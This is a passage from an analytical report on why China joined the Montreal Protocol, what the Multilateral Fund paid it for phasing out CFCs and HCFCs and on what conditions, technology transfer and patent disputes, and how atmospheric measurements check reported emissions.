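The distant deadline must have made joining easier, but it can't explain why China went from refusing the treaty to accepting it. In 1991 membership required little of China, which had to report data, observe the trade rules and stay under a per-head ceiling far above its consumption. At a discount rate of 8%, a dollar of cost due in 2010 counted for about 23 cents in 1991. But the 1987 treaty already included the ten-year delay, and China had refused to join. The London meeting then doubled the final cut from 50% to 100% without lengthening the delay, and China accepted these harsher terms. Richard Smith, the chief American negotiator in 1990, wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) that the fund and the longer timetable were both essential to overcoming Chinese and Indian reluctance. Smith had helped to negotiate both, so his view isn't neutral, but it is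 consistent with this sequence of events.

Access to new refrigerant technology is harder to separate from payment as a motive. Zhao and Ortolano list it among China's aims, and Chinese officials could see that foreign industry was moving away from CFCs. But a country didn't have to join the treaty to buy substitutes. Members agreed to discourage exports to non-members of technology for making and using CFCs, but this didn't cover technology for replacing them. Membership offered better terms and a fund that would pay for the patents and equipment. Most of the technology motive should therefore be counted as part of the side payment, as a payment in kind.

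Diplomacy is a more independent motive, but the dates don't support it as the main cause. Western governments imposed sanctions after the army crushed the protests in Beijing in June 1989, which gave China an obvious interest in appearing cooperative. But China had already demanded a fund in March and May, and it kept to the demand for the next year, when it most needed diplomatic support. Isolation may have shortened the interval between the London meeting and accession, but no document from the talks bears on that. Zhao and Ortolano find that China wanted to look like a responsible power and to keep a leading voice among developing countries, though their best examples come from later, such as the $2.2 million China spent on hosting the parties in 1999. Leading the campaign for a fund also won China standing among developing countries, so in 1989 and 1990 concern for its image could have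 encouraged it to hold out.

Trade restrictions are the most serious remaining alternative to money as an explanation for China's decision to join. They put more pressure on China than its position as a producer would suggest, because imports supplied 40% of the CFCs it consumed in 1991, and from January 1993 every member of the treaty would have to stop selling CFCs to non-members. In the week the parties welcomed China's accession, they also adopted the list of products containing CFCs, including refrigerators and air conditioners, that they would refuse to buy from non-members. Even a government that disliked the treaty would still have had good reason to join before 1993.

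But China could have reduced both losses. Its own CFC production grew quickly in the mid-1990s, and by 1997 imports met only 5% of its consumption, so it could probably have replaced the foreign supply within a few years. The ban on products covered only those that contained CFCs, so a refrigerator maker could convert its export models and keep using CFCs in the ones it sold in China. The ministries had also weighed the trade rules in 1987 and still decided to wait for money.

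The London meeting increased both the payment for joining and the penalty for staying out, so the date of China's accession doesn't show which one led it to join. Most plausibly, trade pressure limited how long China could wait, and the fund determined the terms on which it joined. Without a fund, China might still have joined in late 1992, or it might have built more CFC plants and supplied other countries outside the treaty. The negotiating record doesn't rule out either possibility.

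### India and a later refusal

Pfluger compares China's reasons for joining with India's and concludes that side payments, backed by the threat of sanctions, were the dominant factor for both. Domestic politics were very different in the two countries. In China, the environmental agency saw the Fund as a way to gain authority, scientists pressed for action, and exporters wanted to keep their markets. A phase-out had hardly any such support in India. The environment ministry there considered it costly and unpopular, and scientists preferred to work on local pollution. About two-thirds of India's users of ozone-depleting chemicals were small or informal businesses that the government didn't know how to find.

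China and India both refused the treaty in 1987 and joined after London, which suggests that something in the London package mattered more than their domestic differences. The package contained both money and a tighter trade ban, so we can't tell from this comparison which one mattered. But money wasn't the only factor, because India had the same offer as China and took a year longer to accept it, joining about six months before the export ban. We would expect this timing if exporters and a willing ministry led China to join sooner and the approaching 1993 ban pushed India to join, though two countries are too few to prove it.

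China's later behaviour is a better test of whether money alone was enough. In 1992 the parties agreed the Copenhagen Amendment, which added methyl bromide, a pesticide that Chinese farmers used widely. China needed aid to find out whether the alternatives would work in its soils and climate, but it could receive only preliminary help until it ratified. The environmental agency urged ratification, the Ministry of Agriculture and the state tobacco monopoly opposed it, and China stayed out until 2003. The Fund existed by then, China was its most important recipient, and China still wanted to look responsible. The difference from 1991 was that nobody in Beijing could yet be sure of a workable substitute. In the earlier case, the Ministry of Light Industry had been able to tell the planners that giving up CFCs would do little economic harm once substitutes were available.

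## The Fund's accounts: what China was paid and on what conditions

China's largest agreements with the Fund since it joined the Protocol total about $1.28 billion. That is 29% of the $4.38 billion the Fund had approved for all countries by December 2025.

| Agreement | Year | US$ million | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank's fourth ozone project, mainly CFCs | 1997 | 350 | Closed |
| HCFC consumption, stage I | 2011 | 265 | Approved |
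| HCFC production, stage I | 2013 | 95 | Approved |
| HCFC consumption, stage II | 2016 | 500 | Approved, for release in instalments |
| HCFC production, stage II | By 2026 | 67 | Approved |
| HCFC production, stage III | From 2026 | 47 | Planned, so not in the total |

The first figure, from the World Bank's project record *CN ODS IV PHASE OUT PRJ*, covers the plan to close China's CFC plants, usually reported as $150 million, and a plan for foam makers. The 2011 grant appears in the International Institute of Refrigeration's *China receives 265 million USD from the Multilateral Fund*, and the 2016 grant appears in the World Bank's *China HCFC Phaseout Project Stage II* (2018). The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel lists the sums for HCFC production.

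The 29% is a rough figure because the total leaves out the Bank's first three projects in China and the CFC-era grants other agencies handled. The total also includes sums the Fund agreed to in advance and may not have released in full.

After approving a grant, the Fund passes the money to an agency such as the World Bank. The agency pays the Chinese government, which pays companies as they carry out their contracts. By early 2018, the World Bank had disbursed over 96% of its $168 million stage I project on HCFCs, but the Chinese office in charge had paid companies only 66%. If both percentages refer to the whole grant, about $50 million had reached the government but not yet the companies.

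### From single factories to whole industries

At first the Fund paid for conversions factory by factory. The World Bank's first three ozone projects in China date from 1993 to 1995, and the third used an umbrella arrangement to finance work at individual companies. The World Bank (2014) described the industries as growing fast and scattered across the country. Making ozone-depleting chemicals was becoming more profitable, and the government's rules and enforcement were weak.

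In an industry like that, converting one factory may hardly change the national total. Suppose companies use 50,000 tonnes of a chemical and the Fund pays to convert factories that use 5,000. If the other factories use 10% more, national use falls by only 500 tonnes, a tenth of the amount the Fund paid to eliminate. By 1996 the Chinese government had found that its own controls weren't keeping production and consumption below the targets in its national programme.

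The Fund and China then moved to sector plans, under which the government promises to keep a whole industry below a falling ceiling and the Fund pays in instalments as long as it does. If unconverted companies expand, the government misses its target and puts the next instalment at risk. This made the Chinese government responsible for restraining those companies, over which it had legal powers that the Fund lacked. China adopted sector plans for halons in 1997 and CFC production in 1999, and also had plans for foam and solvents. According to the World Bank's *China Receives US$95 Million Grant to End Production of Ozone-Depleting Global-Warming Gases* (2013), China closed its CFC and halon capacity nearly three years ahead of schedule.

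Sector plans also put the environment ministry in charge of paying out the money. Its Foreign Economic Cooperation Office signs the contracts with companies and runs the programme day to day, overseen by a group drawn from 17 ministries. For stage II of the World Bank's HCFC project, the office was to receive a management fee of 5%.

China's government doesn't have to pay every company to switch. In the foam industry, it gives grants to some manufacturers, supports research and training that all of them can use, and then bans the old chemical in one product line after another. Companies that haven't received a grant by then must switch at their own expense. Under stage I, 60 foam companies signed grant agreements, and the government planned bans in three product lines by 2018.

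The office has to cut supply and demand together. If factories stop using a chemical faster than producers stop making it, the price falls and the remaining users have less reason to switch. If production falls faster than use, the shortage makes illegal production more profitable. The World Bank cited both risks as reasons to finance foam makers and chemical producers within the same project.

### How the HCFC production grant works

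The Fund's largest commitment to phase out production is the April 2013 agreement to end China's HCFC output. At the time, China made 92% of the developing world's HCFCs.

The Fund's rules changed before the bargaining. The Fund had refused to convert plants built after mid-1995, which would have excluded much of China's newer HCFC industry. When the parties brought the HCFC deadlines forward in 2007, they told the Executive Committee to revise that rule and to reconsider "second conversions". These were conversions of factories that the Fund had already paid to give up CFCs and that now had to give up HCFCs.

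**Estimating the cost.** A manufacturer that changes refrigerants has to buy equipment, and the Fund's staff can check the price. A chemical producer that closes a plant mainly loses future profit, which depends on prices and sales that the owner can forecast better than the Fund's Executive Committee can. The Committee can commission a technical audit of the plants to reduce the owner's advantage, and the Fund reported terms of reference for one in 2010.

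The negotiations over money for phasing out production were long and controversial, according to *China Agrees to Massive Climate Mitigation* by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that follows the ozone talks. Negotiators agreed on a ceiling of $385 million for the entire phase-out, though UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013) gives it as $380 million.

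The Committee negotiates and approves the money in stages, and it has not promised to pay the full ceiling. China asked for $210 million for stage II of the production plan, according to the World Bank, and the Committee had approved $67 million by May 2026. With stage I and the amount planned for stage III, China would receive about $209 million in total, or 54% of the ceiling. The Committee evidently bargained hard after 2013, but the published sums don't show what either side gave up in return.

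**Deducting foreign ownership.** The Fund doesn't pay for the part of a company that belongs to owners from richer countries. If a Japanese firm owned 40% of a factory that cost $10 million to convert, the Fund could pay at most $6 million. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel assumes an average deduction of 15% when it estimates the cost of converting manufacturers. Governments have tended to leave foreign-owned factories until late in the phase-out, so the true figure for the remaining factories may be higher.

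**Closing capacity.** The government sets each producer an annual quota and pays it to give up some or all of that quota. Producers can also be paid to close some of their capacity or dismantle a plant. The rate is fixed in dollars per kilogram. At a hypothetical rate of $1.60, the office would pay a company $8 million for giving up 5,000 tonnes of annual production, in instalments as the company met agreed milestones.

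In stage I, nine contracts covered closures and twelve companies agreed to lower quotas. Five of China's 28 HCFC producers shut permanently. UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030* reports that the agreement also requires China to retire capacity that was already idle. Retiring an idle plant makes it harder to raise output later, though it doesn't reduce this year's output.

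The 2013 agreement bars compensated plants from switching to feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals, which doesn't count as production under the Protocol. Without this rule, a producer could take compensation for ending its sales of refrigerant and sell the same HCFC-22 to a Teflon maker. The rule also matters for the climate, because HCFC-22 plants produce the greenhouse gas HFC-23 as a by-product however the HCFC-22 is used. The Environmental Investigation Agency called on China to go further and guarantee that every HCFC plant would destroy its HFC-23.

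An independent consultant appointed by the World Bank checks China's production every year. The Fund can award more money only after confirming that China has met its targets. The verification report for 2024 found China in compliance.

**Interest and penalties.** China may earn interest on grant money that it has received but not yet passed on. The Fund subtracts this interest from later payments, which removes one reason for the government to pay companies slowly. At 3%, the $50 million that China had apparently not yet passed on in 2018 would earn $1.5 million a year. The contracts with producers also carry penalties, which the project's manual sets out. For the Chinese government, losing the next instalment is probably the more important sanction.

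Grants to the users of HCFCs come with similar conditions, but checking them is harder because there are many more factories. One Multilateral Fund agreement on HCFC consumption requires the government to confirm that it has an enforceable licence and quota system. For sector plans, it also requires inspection of at least 5% of the converted production lines.

A sample of that size can miss many violations. Suppose 200 lines are recorded as converted, ten of them still use the old chemical, and inspectors visit ten lines at random. They have about a 59% chance of finding none of the ten offenders. Inspection could still deter cheating if companies faced heavy penalties, and the chance of discovery rises if inspectors return every year. But sampling converted lines can't find factories that never registered, and unregistered factories were part of the problem when illegal CFC-11 production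 was discovered in 2018.

### What each kilogram cost

The Fund paid much less per kilogram in China than elsewhere. In its 2026 study of the Fund's needs, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel compared the average cost of past HCFC projects in China with the average in 14 other countries that still have HCFCs to phase out in manufacturing. The table shows those averages beside the rates in the Fund's cost guidelines, some of which the Panel had to estimate. The foam figures for China are the World Bank's grants divided by the tonnes they were meant to remove.

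| Industry | China, $ per kg | Other countries, $ per kg | Guideline, $ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room air conditioners | 4.74 | 10.05 | 7.15 |
| Industrial and commercial cooling | 6.97 | 14.57 | 15.21 |
| Polyurethane foam | 5.63 in stage I, 3.50 in stage II | 7.37 | 7.83 |

In both cooling industries, the Fund paid China a little under half as much per tonne as it paid the other countries. Scale probably explains much of the difference. A large factory spreads the cost of new equipment over more tonnes, and the World Bank chose its first foam projects partly because a few big companies used much of the chemical. The sector plans lowered the price further, because tonnes that companies cut without a grant still counted towards the national target.

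The Fund may have overpaid even at a low price, because China's real costs may have been lower still. The Panel's figures record what the Committee agreed to pay, not what the companies spent. The World Bank expected Chinese beneficiaries to pay $221 million of the $573 million cost of its stage II project, or 39%. If that forecast was right, the Fund paid well under the full cost, but the $573 million may include improvements that the Fund wouldn't count as incremental.

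Closing production cost less per kilogram than converting users. The World Bank expected the $95 million for stage I to remove 47,000 tonnes of annual production by 2015, at about $2 a kilogram. China removed 58,864 tonnes, which lowered the cost to $1.61. The $265 million consumption grant had a target of 45,000 tonnes, or $5.89 a kilogram, according to a UN Development Programme announcement republished by Pick-upau, a Brazilian environmental group. A tonne that China both made and used could appear in both programmes, as a lost sale for the producer and new equipment for the user.

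The price of closing production then fell steeply. According to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *China announces HCFC shutdown*, the 58,864 tonnes were nearly 16% of the production that China had agreed to close by 2030. On current plans, China will have received 45% of the money for closing them. Closing the other 84% would bring in about $114 million, or 37 cents a kilogram. The accounts fit several explanations. Donors may have paid too much at the start, the remaining production may have lost much of its value as other countries stopped buying HCFCs, or China may by then have been willing to bear more of the cost itself.

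The production agreement looks very cheap for its effect on the climate. The Chinese government said in 2013 that the agreement would prevent emissions equal to 8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. At the $385 million ceiling, that is about 5 cents a tonne.

The 8 billion tonnes correspond to 4.3 million tonnes of HCFCs, or about ten years of production at the baseline level. But if production had stayed at the baseline, the cuts required from 2015 through 2030 would remove only 6.6 years' worth. The government must therefore have assumed that production would otherwise have grown, or counted something beyond those cuts, such as later years. If production is held at the baseline and only those cuts are counted, the price rises to about 7 cents.

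Adding the payments to users, $765 million approved for HCFC consumption, raises the cost to about 14 cents per tonne on the government's figure and 22 cents on the more cautious one. Neither estimate accounts for the warming from the HFCs that replaced some of the HCFCs, or for the companies' own spending. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be only a few dollars a tonne.

### Reported results

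China reports deeper cuts than the treaty requires. The table compares China's combined production of the three main HCFCs with the Protocol's limit, using figures listed by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel.

| Year | Production (ODP tonnes) | Limit (ODP tonnes) | Below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 22,475 | 26,210 | 14% |
| 2018 | 20,714 | 26,210 | 21% |
| 2020 | 16,084 | 18,929 | 15% |
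| 2022 | 15,133 | 18,929 | 20% |
| 2024 | 11,432 | 18,929 | 40% |

The limit fell by half in 2025, to 9,465 ODP tonnes, so the sharp drop before then looks like preparation for the cut. CHEAA, the trade association for China's appliance makers, reports that the government cut the HCFC production quota from 163,573 tonnes in 2025 to 151,411 in 2026. HCFC-22 makes up nearly all of the 2026 quota and comes to about 8,000 ODP tonnes. The quota for HCFC-141b, which is used to make foam, is now zero.

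Some of these cuts went further than the treaty required because China had promised the Fund that they would. In return for the stage I money, China agreed to hold HCFC consumption in 2015 to 16,979 ODP tonnes, which was below the Protocol's limit, and the World Bank reports that it succeeded. China's national plan for 2025 also called for a 73.2% cut in HCFC use, according to Climate Cooperation China, when the treaty required 67.5%. The grants therefore gave donors some influence over how fast China cut HCFCs, even after it had accepted the treaty's deadlines.

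Xinhua's *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026) reports figures given in September 2026 by Xu Bijiu, China's vice minister of ecology and environment. Xu said China had phased out about 720,000 tonnes of all the chemicals combined, over half the total for all developing countries. If so, China made more than half the cuts with about 29% of the money, which is consistent with the lower prices in the Panel's study. The comparison is loose because Xu's total includes cuts that companies made without grants, and the article doesn't specify whether it weights the chemicals by their harm to the ozone layer.

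The World Bank also credits its stage I project with a large cut in HFC-23 emissions. Chinese HCFC-22 plants had earned international carbon credits for destroying this by-product, and the Bank had worried that they would release it once the credits ended. It reports that government support instead brought the emission rate down from 62.5% in 2013 to 2.2% in 2016. It estimates that the avoided emissions were equivalent to 63.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

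All these results rest on declarations by companies and the government, and on inspectors' checks of them. This is reasonably good evidence about production at known plants, because the plants are few and large, a consultant visits every year, and China could lose its next instalment over a false return. It is much weaker evidence about small foam factories, and it can't reveal production that nobody declared. Even if every figure is correct, the accounts don't show how much would have happened without the money. By 2024 China was making 40% less than the treaty allowed, so that limit wasn't what held production down that year. Quotas or falling demand may have done so.

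### The cost of finishing

China still has to end most of its remaining HCFC consumption by 2030. In May 2026 the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel estimated that this would cost the Fund another $334 million. The Panel multiplied the tonnes still eligible for funding by China's historical prices, and used the Fund's standard rate for servicing (repairing and refilling existing equipment). The tonnages below are calculated from the Panel's costs and rates.

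| Use | Tonnes remaining | $ per kg | Cost (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room air conditioners | 13,900 | 4.74 | 66 |
| Industrial and commercial cooling | 13,500 | 6.97 | 94 |
| Servicing | 30,100 | 4.80 | 144 |
| Agencies' fees (9.6%) | | | 29 |
| Total | | | 334 |

Nearly half of the cost before fees is for servicing. This part of the phase-out can't rely on a few large contracts, because the refrigerant goes to repair workers all over the country.

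Deducting 15% from the amounts for the two manufacturing industries, to account for foreign ownership, lowers the total to about $308 million. Paying China the guideline rates instead of its historical ones would raise the total, before that deduction, to about $493 million. The estimate leaves out project management, which might add 5–10%.

The Panel identified a bigger uncertainty, which could lower the figure. The Committee approved stage II of China's consumption plan at lower prices than stage I, and the Panel's historical averages don't fully reflect this. Using the stage II prices for China would have had "a very large impact" on the estimate for all countries' HCFC consumption, so the Panel asked the parties for guidance before doing so. China objected to separate treatment and asked, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Suggestions for additional analysis in a supplementary report on the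 MLF replenishment*, that any review of past costs use the same method and the complete project record for every developing country. That would be fair as a statistical rule, but it would also make it harder for donors to single out China's falling prices.

The Fund will spend much less on production. The Panel set aside $23.5 million for China's HCFC producers in 2027–2029, but only the cost of preparing a plan for cutting HFC production. China's HFC output is already well below the limit that the first cut will impose in 2029.

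If the Panel's timetable held, about $300 million of the $334 million estimated for phasing out China's HCFC consumption (90%) would fall due by 2029. That would be 43% of the Fund's $695 million budget for 2027–2029, which has to serve 144 countries. Some donors already object to funding China at all, so the Committee will probably approve less than the estimate or spread the payments over more years.

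## Studies of firms: what technology China obtained

A Fund grant could pay for new equipment, but a refrigerator maker that gave up CFCs also needed a supplier, engineers who could run the new line and sometimes permission from a patent owner. Chemical companies faced a bigger change, because each new refrigerant has its own production process. Multinationals had patented the first processes for making HCFCs and HFCs, and production began in richer countries.

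### What Article 10A promised

The parties addressed this problem in London by adding an article on technology transfer, UNEP's *Article 10A*. It requires each party to take "every practicable step" to ensure that developing countries quickly receive the best available substitutes "under fair and most favourable conditions".

That duty falls on governments, which didn't own most of the technology. The article doesn't require a government to make a company license its technology, and it sets no price and creates no body to judge whether a price is fair. At least one donor had ruled out compulsion before the London meeting. In Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, the trade minister Lord Trefgarne said normal patent protection should apply and transfer should be "on a commercial basis". A developing country could still complain to the other parties, but the patent owner risked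 nothing by refusing to sell.

*Ten Myths About Intellectual Property Rights* (2016), by the American climate policy group C2ES, notes that the relevant patents typically last 20 years from filing and apply only in the countries where their owners filed them. An American patent therefore couldn't stop a Chinese company from making a refrigerant in China for Chinese buyers, though it could keep the product out of the United States.

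### Four routes to Chinese factories

The most direct way for Chinese firms to obtain technology was to buy equipment with a Fund grant. The appliance maker Haier began working with the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in 1995 to stop using CFCs, according to UNIDO's *China's story of eliminating Freon*. UNIDO has worked with more than 30 Chinese companies. The head of China's appliance association credited UNIDO with bringing in more advanced technology, helping companies apply to the Fund and arranging tours abroad. UNIDO also published case studies of conversions at the freezer maker Qingdao Aucma and the refrigerator maker Huari Group.

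Other companies needed a licence. Cigarette makers used CFC-11 to puff up dried tobacco so that they needed less leaf by weight. A patented process used dry ice instead, and China asked the Fund for $100,000 to $120,000 per machine to license it. The Fund approved money for the licences as part of its plan for the tobacco industry. C2ES found explicit payments for patents in only a limited number of Fund projects. In other projects, suppliers included the cost of their patents in the equipment price, or nobody held a valid patent on the technology.

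Some patent owners let other companies use their technology without charge. The Japanese company Daikin, for example, opened its patents on the use of HFC-32 in air conditioners to other manufacturers. By 2016, C2ES had listed thirteen companies making HFC-32 in China and two in the rest of the world.

In a joint venture, the patent owner brings the technology and keeps a share of the business. Stainless Steel World's *DuPont plans joint venture in China* describes DuPont's agreement with two Chinese companies, Zhonghao and Changshu 3F, to make three HFC blends on which DuPont held the patents. The plant opened in 2004 with DuPont as majority owner. According to ACHR News' *DuPont Starts Plant Production* (2004), DuPont called the venture the first to make these blends "legally" in China, which implies that other companies were already making them without permission.

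Chinese companies also developed their own processes. One of the main problems in making newer refrigerants is that the catalysts soon stop working because their particles fuse together or carbon builds up on them. *A Breakthrough in the Industrialization of Manufacturing Technology* credits a team led by Juhua, a large Chinese chemical company, with solving this problem. By 2016 the Xi'an Modern Chemistry Research Institute and Zhejiang University of Technology had filed patents on ways to make hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), a newer family of refrigerants that barely warm the climate.

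Even if a company has its own process for making a chemical, someone else may hold a foreign patent on using the chemical, for instance in car air conditioners. C2ES notes that patent offices in Europe and the United States have overturned several such patents on HFOs, but that challenges can take years, during which the patents stay in force.

### The partnerships of 2010–2012

Patents on HFOs are one reason Chinese producers went into business with foreign ones. *Growing Apart* (Yang, 2023) traces how Chinese industry responded to the first proposals to limit HFCs, drawing on interviews and observation at the ozone talks.

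| Date | Chinese company | Foreign company | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Changshu 3F Zhonghao | DuPont | A 3,000-tonne line to make HFO-1234yf, a car refrigerant, for DuPont |
| 2012 | Juhua | Honeywell | Production of HFC-152a, which warms the climate less than most HFCs |
| October 2012 | Sinochem Lantian | Honeywell | A joint venture to make HFC-245fa and a newer foaming agent |
| December 2012 | Changshu 3F | Arkema | Arkema buys 5% of the company |

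The Chinese producers had just invested in HFCs and didn't want China to limit them. But the financial crisis had cut foreign demand, and in 2011 the European Union banned HFC-134a from the air conditioners of new car models. The EU was also about to stop accepting the plants' carbon credits for HFC-23. To sell anything newer, the Chinese producers needed the foreign companies' patents and distribution networks.

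These deals brought production to China without making the Chinese partner independent. In 2016 Juhua agreed to make HFO-1234yf for Honeywell to sell in Europe and the United States, according to the trade magazine CHEManager (2016). Yang judges that China's HFC production was as reliant on Western technology as India's. The American energy laboratory NREL found that China had rapidly expanded its output of conventional refrigerants, while US-based companies led in patents and production of advanced ones.

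### Refrigerators and foam in the CFC years

Access to a technology didn't ensure that companies used it. Zhao and Ortolano's *Implementing the Montreal Protocol in China* (1999) compared two industries and found that refrigerator makers cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals faster than foam makers, even though the foam makers needed relatively simple changes. Refrigerator makers faced foreign rivals, heavy advertising of CFC-free models and intense competition for customers. Many foam makers were small, with little money, technical skill or information.

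Zhao and Ortolano found in their later study that more than 1,000 small foam companies received nothing from the Fund, and that many didn't know the Fund or the limits on CFCs existed. Many small companies belonged to townships or villages, sold only nearby, and had little concern about patents or licence fees.

Refrigerator makers also had reasons besides exports to switch from CFCs. In 1993 the government created an environmental label after manufacturers asked for one that would satisfy European requirements. Only a few manufacturers exported to Europe, but many others cut their use of CFCs because they expected the label to help them sell at home. By July 1998, 27 of China's fewer than 40 refrigerator makers had earned the label. A company that sold only in China could therefore have a commercial reason to switch, which makes it harder to credit the Fund for every such conversion.

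The government's limited skills also slowed the projects. The environmental agency's project office opened in 1992 with no standard procedure for applications. Companies didn't know how to write a proposal that the Fund would accept, and neither the agency nor the industrial ministries could give them much help. The agency also kept local environmental bureaus out of the work until 1997. Some bureaus first heard of a project when officials invited them to approve the finished factory, and one refused, which delayed the opening by six months. In 1996 China's production of ozone-depleting chemicals was 94% above the government's target, and its consumption was 65% above.

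The industrial ministries collected the consumption figures and had a reason to overstate them, because higher figures could bring in more money. After 1997 the local bureaus began to check the companies' reports. The agency also had halon producers bid for the money to close their lines and funded the lowest bids per kilogram first, so a producer that exaggerated its costs risked getting nothing. Zhao and Ortolano attribute much of the later fall in output to bidding and production quotas. They also say training, much of it paid for by the Fund, helped China improve. That training was a form of technology transfer, though it involved no patents.

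### The disputes over HFC-134a

HFC-134a, which replaced CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners, caused the best-known disputes over access to technology. An Indian company that wanted to produce it was quoted $25 million for the technology, although estimates put the actual cost at no more than $8 million, according to *A case of myopia?* in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth. The magazine argued that the big producers preferred to export the finished chemical. A patent owner that sells the process creates a competitor, so it has reason to set a price that few buyers will pay.

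Down To Earth's *The gas game* says that the Fund wouldn't pay for patents and royalties, and that developing countries turned to HCFCs instead. C2ES disputes the claim about the Fund, because the parties' list of eligible costs includes both. But it accepts that the Fund's preference for the cheapest option and its limits on operating costs may have restricted what it paid in practice. The Fund's grants to chemical producers also mainly covered lost profit. A company might therefore not have received money for a licence fee even if the rules covered it.

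Other evidence suggests that patents delayed production more than they prevented it. IGSD's *Cooling India with Less Warming* (2014) argues that patents have not historically been an obstacle to chemical production in developing countries, partly because they have often expired by the time those countries must switch. But the British company INEOS was still enforcing a patent on one HFC-134a process in 2008.

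Sinochem, a Chinese state-owned company, was already selling HFC-134a in the United States. INEOS filed a complaint against it with the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe American patents. In September 2008 Sinochem agreed to stop selling some of its HFC-134a there. In December a judge found that the rest infringed too, and INEOS announced that the judge had recommended a ban on all of it. The Commission overruled the judge in August 2009. Its *Notice of Commission Determination to Reverse the Remand Determination* (2009) found the one patent claim still in dispute invalid because the process would have been obvious to a skilled person in the field.

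The ruling doesn't establish where Sinochem's process came from, because an invalid patent can't be infringed. But within two decades of the London meeting, a Chinese company could make HFC-134a well enough to compete in the United States. American producers later turned to trade law. In *1,1,1,2-Tetrafluoroethane (R-134a)*, the U.S. International Trade Commission found in 2022 that ending the anti-dumping duty on the Chinese product would probably harm American industry again.

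India's complaint and China's success are compatible. A high licence price hurts a company that has no other way to obtain the process, but China had state-owned companies and public laboratories that could work on a process themselves. It also used some of the Fund's money for closing CFC plants to help develop an HFC-134a plant.

### Air conditioners that run on propane

Funding can sometimes let a manufacturer use a different refrigerant instead of licensing a patented one. HFOs fit into existing appliances with little redesign, but many patents cover them. Propane, which the industry calls R-290, is cheap but requires more changes to the appliance. A Fund grant for equipment is therefore more useful for a switch to propane than for a switch to HFOs.

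The Chinese government steered companies the same way. Eleven of the twelve chemicals in its first draft list of recommended HCFC substitutes were natural ones such as propane. A second draft added two HFOs for making foam but left out HFO-1234yf. China's cooling manufacturers received $53.5 million from the Fund between 2011 and 2013, and Yang reports that they spent most of it converting production lines from HCFCs to propane. By 2015 they could make 4 to 5 million propane air conditioners a year. Even if all the money had gone into those lines, the Fund would have paid only $11 to $13 per unit of annual capacity.

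Inside Climate News' *Chinese Factories Want to Make Climate-Friendly Air Conditioners* reports that two of the Fund-supported lines in the city of Wuhu were producing units that contained HFC refrigerants when a journalist visited in September 2020. Two lines are too few to estimate how common this was. The units met the Fund's original aim of protecting the ozone layer, but without most of the climate benefit that propane would have brought. Some of the grants were never meant to fund a switch to propane. In early 2013 the environment ministry signed contracts with four appliance makers to replace 2,858 tonnes of HCFCs, 59% of that amount with HFC-32.

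### Why China became the largest producer

By 1997 China made 34% of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals. ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs* (2013) calls China the largest producer and consumer of HCFCs, and Yang says it makes two-thirds of the world's HFCs. China is also the leading exporter of home cooling equipment, with 33.5% of world air conditioner exports and 22.8% of world refrigerator exports.

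The Fund paid for little of this capacity because its rules leave owners to pay for expansion. Even in air conditioning, where its support was prominent, the lines it converted to propane made up about 5% of China's capacity, according to Inside Climate News.

China's raw materials and the scale of its home market explain more. HCFCs and HFCs contain fluorine, which producers get from the mineral fluorite, and Yang reports that China has the world's largest fluorite reserves. ChemChina describes the reserves of its subsidiary Sinochem Lantian as the largest in China and the second largest in the world. A huge home market for appliances let factories grow before they exported. Industrial policy also helped, as state-owned companies invested heavily in HFCs after China had agreed to give up HCFCs.

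Chinese producers also had two advantages that did not come from the Fund. The treaty's timetable gave them a grace period, during which they increased their exports of CFCs and halons to South-East Asia as richer countries stopped making them. Carbon credits for HFC-23 later supplied a large part of some producers' profits.

India had the same grace period and access to the same Fund, yet its producers sold mostly at home, and the country imported some widely used refrigerants from China. So the Fund alone can't explain why China pulled ahead. It may have mattered in combination with China's other advantages, especially for refrigerator makers in the 1990s, which needed CFC-free models to keep selling abroad. Without the Fund, China would probably still have become a dominant producer of refrigerants, but it would have made the older ones for longer.

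### A replacement for the banned product

The Fund paid for technology that allowed Chinese companies to do without CFCs but didn't help them make better or cheaper CFCs. A refrigerator maker with a converted line could keep its customers and no longer had a reason to oppose the ban, so each transfer made compliance cheaper. Donors could also share the technology without strengthening the activity they wanted to stop, which may not be possible with AI technology.

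But companies that replaced CFCs with HCFCs, or HCFCs with HFCs, gained a financial interest in the next chemical that the treaty would limit. Sinochem Lantian's profits from HFC-134a and other substitutes rose 48% between 2010 and 2011. The company was still building HFC plants when the Center for American Progress (2013) called China's chemical industry the biggest barrier to change on HFCs.

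## Measurements of the air: whether the paid-for cuts happened

Most of the evidence for China's cuts comes from companies, officials and inspectors who visit known factories. Air samples provide a check that doesn't require access to China, and AI limits may have no equivalent. CFCs have no natural source, and most of what is produced eventually escapes into the air. Secret production therefore leaves more CFCs in the air than expected at a time when levels should be falling.

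### From concentrations to emissions

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and an international network, AGAGE, measure these gases at remote sites where the air is well mixed. Scientists work out world emissions from the amount of gas in the air and how fast that amount changes:

$$E = \Delta B + \frac{B}{\tau}$$

Here $E$ is a year's emissions, $B$ is the amount in the atmosphere, $\Delta B$ is its change over the year, and $\tau$ is the gas's lifetime, the average time before it breaks down.

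*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) uses an atmospheric lifetime of 57.5 years for CFC-11. Its measurements imply that the atmosphere held about 6 million tonnes on average from 2002 to 2012, so about 105,000 tonnes should have broken down each year. The amount in the atmosphere fell by only about 51,000 tonnes a year, so emissions must have added about 54,000 tonnes a year.

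That total depends on the assumed lifetime. If the true lifetime were 52 years, emissions would be about 11,000 tonnes a year higher. But they would be higher by nearly the same amount every year, so scientists know the change in emissions better than the level.

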